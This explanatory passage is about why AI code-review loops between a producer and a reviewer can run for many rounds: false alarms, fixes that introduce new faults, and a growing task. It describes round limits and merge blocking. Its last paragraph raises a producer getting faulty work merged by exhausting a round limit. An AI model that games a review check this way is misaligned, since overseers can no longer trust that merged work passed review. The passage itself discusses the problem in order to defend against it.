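A producer and a reviewer can go back and forth for many rounds. According to paddo, one of Anthropic's changes went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Paddo also describes a change of his own in which every round uncovered more refund bugs. Many were real, but some may have been introduced by the previous round's fixes.

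False alarms are the first of at least three causes of such loops. Suppose a reviewer has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm in each round, even though the program is correct. If the rounds are independent, a clean report will take an average of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 rounds, and about one program in 13 will still not have one after 50. Rates this high are plausible when a reviewer looks for any possible problem. Song's reviewers, for example, raised about five false positives per artefact.

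Repairs can also create new faults. If each repair has a 30% chance of introducing another fault, clearing ten faults takes about 10 ÷ 0.7, or 14, repairs. If each repair introduces one new fault on average, the expected number of faults never falls.

The third cause is a task that keeps growing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. An old bug may deserve attention, but it doesn't have to delay an unrelated repair. Anthropic's commercial reviewer labels such bugs separately, so a team can record them and deal with them later.

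Limiting the number of rounds controls the cost, but the system also needs a rule for what happens at the limit. If it then accepts the change automatically, a producer can get faulty work through by failing to fix it three times. Anthropic's process avoids this by blocking a merge while findings remain open.
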